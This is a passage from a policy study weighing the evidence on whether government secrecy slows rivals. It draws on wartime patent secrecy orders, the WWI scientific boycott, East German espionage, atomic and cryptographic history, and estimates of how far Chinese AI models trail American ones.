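Patents owned by contractors of the U.S. Office of Scientific Research and Development showed no loss, and there was no clear effect across all owners combined. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Secrecy may therefore do less damage at home when the people most likely to use a discovery can still learn about it.

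The main weakness of this test is that patents did not list citations until February 1947. It therefore misses any follow-on work patented before then, including most of what was done while the orders were in force. Gross also could not establish how much the programme set back the country as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that demobilisation could explain. They might have grown faster without the orders, but he had no comparable fields against which to test this.

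Some officials running the programme had similar worries. At a meeting in August 1945, officials discussed whether peacetime orders would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, reported that contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market first.

### Whether the orders kept the inventions out of sight

Gross tested whether inventors obeyed secrecy orders by tracking 1,143 words that first appeared in the title of a patent application between 1940 and 1945. About a hundred of them, including "radar" and "penicillin", came from secret patents. He measured how often each word appeared in the text of non-secret patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned.

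Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in the scanned books than other new words. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed high for at least ten years. Relative to other new words, the share of books containing a typical word from a secret patent rose by about 7 per thousand, a large change given that the average new word appeared in fewer than 6 books per thousand. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but not restricted showed no jump.

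This is good evidence that sensitive technology stayed out of public view, but weaker evidence that secrecy orders were responsible, because the government also classified its own research and took other security measures, which it relaxed at about the same time. Words such as "radar" might also have become popular in 1945 because the public was hearing about the war's new inventions.

The test measures how little was published, not what enemies knew. A spy who steals a design does not publish it, and work on the same problem in a foreign laboratory with its own secrecy rules would not show up in American books. Germany already had working radar when the war began, so American secrecy could protect particular designs but not the basic idea. The word counts do not support the claim in NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an early version of the study,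 that the programme kept inventions "out of enemy hands".

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The wartime results might not apply to peacetime, when governments spend less on weapons research and inventors have less reason to cooperate. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri examined orders under the 1951 Act. They found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret for a time and then released.

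Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study looks at citations to the earlier patents that the secret ones built on. Suppose two companies patent radar antennas in 1980, and both patents receive the same number of citations over the next six years. In 1986, somebody improves on each antenna. The patent office makes one improvement secret and lets the other become public. If secrecy slows research, fewer new inventions should then build on the antenna whose improvement is secret than on the other.

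De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched such pairs by field, year, number of earlier citations, and whether the owner was in the United States or abroad. Their main comparison covers secrecy of at least three years and includes 505 earlier patents that led to a secret invention and 1,244 that led to a public one. While the orders were in force, the patents that led to secret inventions received about 41% fewer citations than expected. The shortfall was 45% when they counted up to five years after publication, so the missing inventions did not appear once the secrets were released.

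The estimated loss depends on the method. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave 29% during secrecy, and stricter matching gave 50%. Using a computer to measure how closely the text of later patents resembled the originals, instead of counting citations, gave about a quarter.

Short secrecy orders provide an especially convincing check. American patent applications at the time stayed confidential until the patent office granted them, typically after about two years, so an order that lasted less than a year hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant effect from these orders, as expected if disclosure was what mattered.

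As in the wartime study, fewer patents may not mean fewer inventions. Companies in sensitive fields might have avoided the patent office, or their own follow-on inventions might have received secrecy orders. Citations also fell among companies without Defense Department contracts, which were less likely to know about the orders, so avoidance probably does not explain the whole decline. Follow-on inventions under secrecy orders could still be missing from the count.

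The study covers only inventions that the government eventually released, so the most sensitive ones may be missing. It also excludes citations by foreign patents. The 41% loss is therefore an estimate of how much secrecy hindered American inventors, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for foreign inventors.

### Scientists cut off after 1914

The First World War provides the best measure of harm to people deprived of information. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the war split scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

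Researchers measured the break in scientific exchange during the First World War partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on new journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. By 1917 the delay was about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it was still 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

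Iaria and colleagues studied papers from 160 leading journals and found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from the author's own country. Most scientists probably did not know about the newer enemy work, because citations to enemy papers from before the war did not fall. If scientists had read the newer papers but refused to cite them out of hostility, they would probably have cited the older ones less too.

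The study estimated the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied heavily on enemy research with others who had not. American biochemists had depended on Germany, and 32% of their citations to the most important research were to work from enemy countries, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. Their new papers also contained fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

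Losing access to the best 1% of research reduced scientists' output at least twice as much as losing access to the best 3%. Productive scientists lost far more output than others. For scientists in fields like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in the chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination was as large as the entire pre-war chance. These papers are very rare, so that estimate is less certain than the one for ordinary publications. The affected fields had not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war.

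The war disrupted science in many other ways. The results held when Iaria and colleagues checked for several of these, including combat in the scientist's country, civilian deaths and work on chemical weapons. They also searched more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. But scientists who had relied on *allied* foreign research also published somewhat less, and in the main estimates the difference between them and those who had relied on enemy research was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the general collapse of travel and correspondence.

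The break was also much broader than any secrecy order, because scientists lost nearly all contact with the enemy camp, including conferences, letters and whole runs of journals. Hiding selected discoveries while letting other research circulate would probably harm a rival less, unless the government chose exactly the discoveries that mattered most.

### What East Germany gained by spying

A rival that cannot read scientific information openly may steal it. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated how much stolen information helped East Germany, using its intelligence service's records of what informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. They matched these reports to industries and tested whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries where it received more information.

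They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany had reached half the West German level with the spying, it would have reached only about 43% without it.

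Most of East Germany's gain from industrial espionage came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. According to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a research summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, spying was particularly effective in industries where East Germany was not too far behind. This makes sense, since a factory can use a stolen design only if it has the machines and skills to make the product.

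The main risk to the estimate is that spies and investment may have gone to the same industries. If East German planners told spies to concentrate on industries that were about to receive new factories, productivity would have risen there even if the spies had found nothing. Glitz and Meyersson allowed for several other ways technology could have reached the East, and the result held. Productivity is also hard to measure in a planned economy, where officials set prices. The results were similar when they used output per worker instead, but that measure also depends on official prices.

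Even so, two decades of spying by a large and successful service narrowed the gap without closing it. Theft helped East Germany's industry but did little to make up for its inefficiency.

### Weighing the home loss against the rival's

The wartime programme supports the first of the five claims, that the state can reach the information, but only for inventors who applied for patents. Heavy use of secrecy orders may also mean that the patent office sees fewer of the inventions it wants to control, because firms may respond by keeping them to themselves, as officials feared in 1945.

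The second claim is that a secrecy order stops the release of information. Gross provides good evidence that information under such orders stayed out of print for up to five years, but East Germany's spying shows how much can leak without being published.

Indirect evidence moderately supports the third claim, that the rival cannot get the knowledge another way. If American biochemists could easily have rediscovered what the Germans knew, their output would not have fallen so far. East Germany would have gained little from spying if its own laboratories could have produced the same results. But scientists in neutral countries kept citing work from both camps throughout the First World War, so a determined government could have learned a good deal through them.

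The four studies measure papers, patents and industrial output rather than weapons, so they do not test whether the rival's forces need the information. A one-third drop in a biochemist's publications, for example, does not imply an equal drop in military strength.

The fifth claim, that the loss at home is smaller than the rival's, matters most here, but no study measures both losses from the same act of secrecy. The percentages cannot be compared either, because one is a 41% fall in the inventions that build on certain patents and the other is a 33% fall in the papers of a whole profession.

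There is reason to expect a secrecy order to cause a large loss at home, because it also takes a discovery away from domestic researchers, who are usually its main readers. In the First World War, scientists could still read everything their own countrymen published. In the journals that Iaria and colleagues studied, about 69% of citations to recent research went to work from the author's own country and only 15% to work from the enemy camp. Hiding a typical paper from everyone would therefore have kept it from more readers at home than in the enemy camp.

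A government can reduce this loss by letting trusted researchers share the secret with each other, as OSRD contractors could. It can also restrict as little as possible, since the studies of scientists and spies both suggest that a small number of discoveries account for most of the value. These discoveries are hard to recognise in time. Iaria and colleagues identified the best 1% of papers using citations accumulated over almost a century. The wartime reviewers chose inventions that proved more important than average, so officials can do better than chance, but the reviewers had to restrict thousands of applications to catch the few important ones.

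### How far the results apply to AI

AI methods go out of date much faster than the chemistry and electronics of the 1940s did, so even a short delay could hurt a rival. Secrecy would also do harm at home sooner, because researchers who miss one advance may spend months repeating work that others have already done. The two patent studies suggest that secrecy removes a generation of follow-on inventions, and in AI that generation may last months instead of years.

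The companies that lead AI research sell mainly to private customers, as did the firms without OSRD contracts, which suffered most from the wartime orders. The largest AI developers might cope better, since they already keep many of their methods secret. Gross points out that established firms can even benefit from secrecy orders that deprive their competitors of information. Start-ups and universities, which depend more on published research, would probably suffer most. War, or preparation for it, must also have helped persuade inventors in the 1940s to accept orders that they might now fight in court.

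AI researchers also move between countries far more than scientists once did. Between 1900 and 1914, only 1.1% of the university scientists in the two camps moved from one to the other. Many of the researchers at the top American AI companies are foreign nationals. A secrecy order that barred them from working on a secret method would exclude many of the people who could improve it, but if they were allowed to stay, the government would have to trust them not to reveal the method if they later went home.

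The delays of the First World War also depended on journals being printed and shipped. A German journal had to cross an ocean in wartime to reach Harvard, whereas today a single copy of a paper or a set of model weights on a public server can reach every laboratory in the world within hours. Partial secrecy was therefore more effective in 1917 than it is now. An order that stopped nine copies out of ten would have slowed a rival considerably then, but a rival usually needs only one copy of a digital file.

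## What the cases of atomic research and cryptography show

Averages over thousands of patents and papers cannot show what happens when someone hides a single discovery on which a new weapon may depend. The histories of atomic research and cryptography are closer to that situation. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold findings that could have helped Germany build a nuclear reactor, and their government later tried to keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop civilian researchers from spreading strong encryption, because foreign governments could use it to make their messages unreadable.

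### The physicists' pact of 1939

When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom can split and release energy, a process called fission. If each split also releases two or more neutrons, these can split more atoms in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret.

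Early in 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, tried to organise physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep fission research from Germany. Under his plan, they would still send papers to journals, so that they could later prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed, and a group at Columbia University held back its results.

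Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact against publishing. They doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared losing credit and money to anyone who broke it. They also thought that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway, and because of an inaccurate press release, they believed that Americans had already published. In April 1939 they reported that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). German scientists soon wrote to two government ministries about the prospects of fission, and Weart credits the French paper with prompting official nuclear research in both Germany and Britain.

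The pact failed because one laboratory was outside it. A government secrecy order has the same weakness, because it binds only people that government can reach.

The war made physicists more willing to withhold their work. Szilard held back one of his own papers in February 1940, and that summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists decided which ones to hold back, and the government took no part. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, later said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy (quoted in Mark and Scher).

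### Whether silence misled Germany about graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. The choice depended on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area each atom presents to a passing neutron. For carbon, they measure it in millibarns (one millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

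In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's cross section as 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite's neutron absorption in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Germany relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough.

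Weart argues that if Fermi had published his graphite results, the course of the war might conceivably have changed. Mark and Scher quote an official American history of classification that makes much the same claim. If this claim is right, the graphite episode is the best example on record of a withheld paper holding back an enemy.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the results in the wartime reports with modern data. They found that the withheld number would not have been new to the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. Fermi's matching result was probably partly due to experimental error, since an American repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

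The real difference was in the graphite. Boron, a common impurity, absorbs neutrons so strongly that one atom of it does as much harm as roughly 240,000 carbon atoms. The table gives the corrected figures that Park and colleagues calculated.

| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million by weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |
| Best American graphite, late 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
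| American graphite from the Speer company | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite from Siemens | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe tried to account for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash, but he did not know that much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test in the same month and also underestimated the impurities. Szilard guessed that boron was evaporating, but an expert at his graphite supplier told him this was unlikely. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle made a similar guess and by April 1941 had found boron in the type of graphite Bothe used. The two sides were working on the same problem at almost the same pace, without any contact.

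By February 1942 the German army's weapons office knew about the boron impurities in graphite but still rejected the material, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans made it from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and they had the highest priority rating in the war economy, which let them take over a large manufacturer's production. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, then relied increasingly on poorer coke made from coal, which German steelmakers also badly needed. The army had also decided to support only nuclear work that was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future.

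Park and colleagues conclude that Germany's decision was rational, not a blunder. In *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, Reed (2020) likewise considers the experiment well conceived and executed, though its result was wrong.

The argument that secrecy held Germany back is strongest for the period after Hanle's discovery. In early 1941 a published American figure would have supported Heisenberg's prediction against Bothe's measurement, and the Germans might have started looking for cleaner carbon sooner. But they would still have needed hundreds of tons of it. Fermi's silence may have confused the Germans for some months, but it is unlikely to have kept them from building a reactor, and even less likely to have kept them from building a bomb.

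Another withheld paper had a clearer military use. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner not to publish. That July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army much the same thing, though he expected the useful element to be neptunium, not plutonium. Keeping Turner's idea secret therefore gained about two months.

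Hiding know-how can also reveal the status of a research program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Western allies must be working on a bomb. Soviet intelligence already had reports of this work, so his letter may not have changed much.

### The Soviet bomb

The US government took over the task of keeping atomic research secret when it set up the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that Soviet spies still passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were communists who approached the Soviet side themselves.

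The most valuable secret was the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest nuclear weapon fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they are large enough for a runaway chain reaction. But uranium-235 is very hard to separate from the much more common uranium-238. Plutonium is easier to produce but needs a far more complicated weapon, in which explosives squeeze a ball of it from all sides. Squeezing helps because the amount of plutonium needed falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density reduces the amount needed to a quarter.

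Two spies independently supplied this design. Because their reports matched, Soviet leaders were reassured that American counterintelligence had not planted a false one, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test in August 1949. Other spies supplied part of a bomb's trigger, a tiny sample of uranium-235, and plans of the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

The theft also undermined a separate policy, in which the United States and its Western allies tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235, but was adequate for making plutonium. Because Soviet scientists had learned from the theft how to build a plutonium bomb, the ore shortage held them back less than the allies had hoped.

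*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying. Most historians' estimates of the time that spying saved range from one to three years. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their first, a copy of the American design, so they could probably have built one without the stolen plans before long. Even a short delay might have mattered, because Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South less than a year after the first Soviet test, though nobody can show that having the bomb led him to do so.

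Most of the effort in the Manhattan Project went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do that work too, whatever documents it obtained. It had to mine uranium, build reactors and train a very large workforce. It also had to develop *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by practice and documents do not fully convey. Spies who fled to the Soviet Union could have passed on some of this knowledge in person, but the authorities did not trust them enough to make much use of them.

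British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, so they had the knowledge and the practical skill. After Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain had to build its own reactors and plutonium plant. It tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a long account of how it had built the bomb. Smyth wrote that by June 1940 the Columbia group had settled on a mixture of graphite and uranium as probably the easiest way to produce a chain reaction, and he mentioned that spring's measurements of carbon. Fermi had reluctantly withheld this information, which anyone could now buy.

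The government had several reasons for publishing the Smyth Report on the atomic bomb project. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about something so important, and some expected the Soviet Union to find out most of it anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted a clear rule for journalists and his tens of thousands of former employees: they could discuss what was in the report and nothing else. He left out the technical details that he thought mattered most.

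His critics thought that even a general outline would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, judges the critics "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers, while stolen documents filled some of the gaps. The report also indicated which methods had worked, which helped them avoid dead ends. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the largest secret, that a bomb was possible at all.

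### Why later programmes needed more than secrets

In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. So even then, a government with competent scientists did not need to steal a design.

Nuclear material has been harder for states to obtain than knowledge of how to build a bomb. Libya bought parts for uranium centrifuges, along with drawings of a working bomb, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It never enriched uranium on a useful scale and gave up the programme in 2003. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and plutonium and seal the stores, but they cannot measure or lock up knowledge in the same way.

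Secrets about how to make the material still mattered. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and they gave Pakistan a valuable start. But Pakistan needed years of foreign purchases and engineering to turn the drawings into a plant. Secrecy held rivals back most when it protected industrial know-how and export controls also kept the necessary parts scarce.

### Secrecy orders on makers of codes

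Code-making requires no scarce material. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient had to share a secret key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described *public-key cryptography*, which avoids this by having each person publish one key and keep a related one private.

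Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a practical version of public-key cryptography, called RSA, in 1977. It relies on a computer being able to easily multiply two prime numbers of a hundred digits each, when nobody then knew a practical way to recover the primes from the product. According to an internal NSA history cited in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency already regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without seeing any secret papers.

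In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society that published much of this research. He warned that printing or presenting such papers could break weapons export rules. He did not mention where he worked, but journalists soon found out. The NSA's own history describes the letter as his own initiative.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that Hellman himself could go to jail if a court disagreed. The lawyer also thought a professor could withstand a court case better than students could, so that October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference at Cornell University while two of them stood beside him on the stage. Nobody was prosecuted. By then the public could also write to MIT for a report on RSA, and 7,000 people did.

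The NSA had more power over people who applied for patents. On April 21, 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a device for protecting computer data. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, records that students waiting in his office overheard the call in which he first learned of the order. He was supposed to give the government the names of people who had his technical report, but his department might have sent it to anyone who asked. The patent office withdrew the order in June, after newspapers covered the story.

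At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and two other inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. NSA staff disagreed about the order. One official thought it was "too late to try to close the door" on a technique already in wide public use, according to a declassified article quoted in a reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to err on the side of national security. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the patent office lifted the order in October.

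Inman later told the committee that the order had helped the inventors sell their scrambler, because their publicists could argue that if the NSA wanted to suppress it, it must be worth buying. He also said that Davida would not have received an order if he had simply published in a journal.

### Inman's case and the voluntary reviews

Inman set out his reasons in January 1979, in what the NSA's history calls the first public speech by a director of the agency. He argued that uncontrolled publication of cryptographic research endangered the country. The NSA's work included reading foreign messages, which it could do only if other governments used codes it could break. If good codes became public, those governments might adopt them.

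Some of Inman's staff argued for doing nothing, because a public quarrel would alert foreign governments to the weakness of their codes. Inman first sought a new law, a draft of which would have let a government board restrict sensitive research for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The draft made no progress in Congress, which wanted fewer military restrictions on trade. The Justice Department had advised in 1978 that the existing arms export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private researchers from disclosing their ideas about cryptography. Inman disagreed, and the advice remained unpublished until the House committee released it in 1980.

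He then turned to persuasion. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought researchers and officials together, and they agreed on voluntary review. Before publishing, authors could send their papers to a five-member board with a minority of NSA members. Hellman, who had come to accept that the agency had a real concern, voted for the scheme. Davida opposed any controls. The House committee worried that the researchers were accepting on faith a danger that nobody would describe to them.

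The board asked for few changes, most of them easy to make. The NSA even helped get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application by Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the scheme lasted about ten years and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

It is hard to call this a success for secrecy. The board may have asked for few changes because it judged well or because it saw few papers that mattered, and the central ideas were public before it began work. The NSA had approved the grant proposal that led to RSA because the wording was too general for its reviewers to see what might follow. Reviewers of AI research would face the same difficulty with, for example, a proposal for a better way to train models.

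Inman's worst fears did not come true either. He told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that the new methods had spread much more slowly than he had expected. Less foreign traffic was encrypted than his agency had projected, so it lost less than it had feared. He recalled no demand for encryption outside governments, even after many good systems became available. Publishing a discovery may therefore do less harm than officials expect, because people do not necessarily use what is available. By then Inman had also come to worry about theft from poorly protected American companies, and he said he would have asked how quickly they could get the new codes.

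### The same discovery, in secret and in public

British government cryptographers invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found essentially the Diffie-Hellman method in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

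The secrecy kept the work from leaking to Diffie and Hellman or to the MIT group, but both repeated it independently. Diffie and Hellman published two years after Williamson's work, and the MIT group published four years after Cocks's. The growing use of computers had given them a reason to work on the problem, and a few able mathematicians could solve it without a laboratory or government money on the scale of a weapons programme.

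GCHQ's silence also left the commercial development, the patents and much of the credit to Americans. A state that keeps research secret to hold back a rival can lose its own lead.

### The collapse of encryption export controls

The NSA could also try to weaken the codes that the public used. In the 1970s IBM designed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and government offices adopted. IBM had planned keys of 64 binary digits, or bits, but the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 256 times as long as trying every 48-bit key. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard, a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs calls misleading.

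The government also restricted the export of encryption products. People still used DES widely abroad, according to the NSA's own history, which cites a 1994 study that counted some 1,952 products in 33 countries. American companies could usually export only software with keys of about 40 bits, and a 40-bit key is 65,536 times easier to find by search than a DES key. Foreign customers could buy better products elsewhere or download them.

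In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have provided strong encryption for communications but let government agencies keep copies of the keys. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that companies and security researchers opposed the chip, and that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in its design. The administration eventually dropped the proposal. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption off the weapons list, while Daniel Bernstein was still fighting the export rules in court, and in 2000 it let companies export most products after a single review.

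The export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for a while. They encouraged companies to ship weak encryption as standard, and many users never changed it. But some of the harm was domestic and lasted long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections that should have been secure.

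### Which conditions AI research shares

Three conditions largely account for the different outcomes.

| Condition | Atomic weapons | Cryptography | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could rediscover the result | Physicists in several national programmes | Small groups of mathematicians | Many researchers in several countries |
| Scarce materials | Uranium-235 and plutonium | None | Advanced chips, mostly for developing models |
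| Commercial demand | Almost none for bombs | Strong once business moved onto computers | Very strong |

Rediscovery was common in both histories, so secrecy alone rarely gained much more than a few years. In the atomic case, the shortage of bomb material added a second delay that knowledge alone could not remove. Commercial demand matters because it gives people a financial reason to look for the same result and companies a reason to fight restrictions. In rediscovery and commercial demand, AI research looks much more like cryptography than atomic research. Castro notes that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in existing codes, so software can now help with rediscovery too.

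AI needs chips, somewhat as atomic weapons need materials such as plutonium. Unlike plutonium, though, chips are in ordinary business use all over the world, and companies rent them out over the internet.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying matters more if AI progress depends on new ideas than if it comes mainly from running familiar methods on more chips. It also describes researchers' "taste", their sense of which problems are worth pursuing, as tacit knowledge that would be hard to steal.

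The Soviet ore shortage suggests an exception. A stolen design made that shortage less serious, and a stolen training method could likewise ease a shortage of chips. The Ohio company's method, which needs a tenth of the usual computing power, would be most useful to a country with such a shortage. The case for keeping a method secret is therefore stronger if the method reduces the need for chips and the rival lacks them, unless the rival's own researchers are about to find it.

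Two cases are too few to establish how often secrecy works. Nobody can know what would have happened in the 1940s if Fermi's paper had been published, and the atomic and cryptographic cases differ in many ways besides these three. Much of the evidence on cryptography also comes from the NSA's own account, parts of which the agency redacted before release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many foreign messages the slow spread of better codes allowed it to read.

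The choice of cases probably makes secrecy look weaker than it is, because historians can write only about secrets that came out. In 1980, six American secrecy orders still covered code-making inventions from the 1930s, and Inman told Congress that the inventions still deserved protection. A few government employees had made them at a time when hardly anyone else worked on such machines and private companies had little reason to develop them.

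## How AI know-how reaches rival developers

AI has many researchers outside government, unlike code-making in the 1930s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese companies trailed them by seven months on average, with delays ranging from four to 14 months. During most of that period the leading American companies published little about how they trained their best models, so the delays give a rough test of the third claim, that a rival cannot get the know-how another way.

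### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. It then works out how long ago the leading American model reached the score that the best Chinese model has now.

A newer comparison, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, measures how far open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights. The average gap for 2026 is four months under a generous rule. Epoch reruns the comparison many times on random samples of the test results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. The gap grows to six months under a stricter rule based on each model's single best estimate.

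CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a longer delay. It examined the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind.

In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best American models in one test of building web pages, and that American officials had until then been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.

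DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated in October that they were three to six months behind, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). In December, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) cited experts who put the gap at about 90 days.

| Estimate by | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
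| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–25 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| DeepSeek researchers | Their own models and the frontier, October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

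The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests that Moonshot published itself, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. But government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A developer can choose tests that suit its model, and Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on tests than in practical use.

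Some analysts report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). According to Stanford University's AI Index, the American lead was 2.7% in March and the gap had "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). A percentage gap in test scores does not translate into time, because a 6% gap could last a year if models improve slowly or a few weeks if they improve fast.

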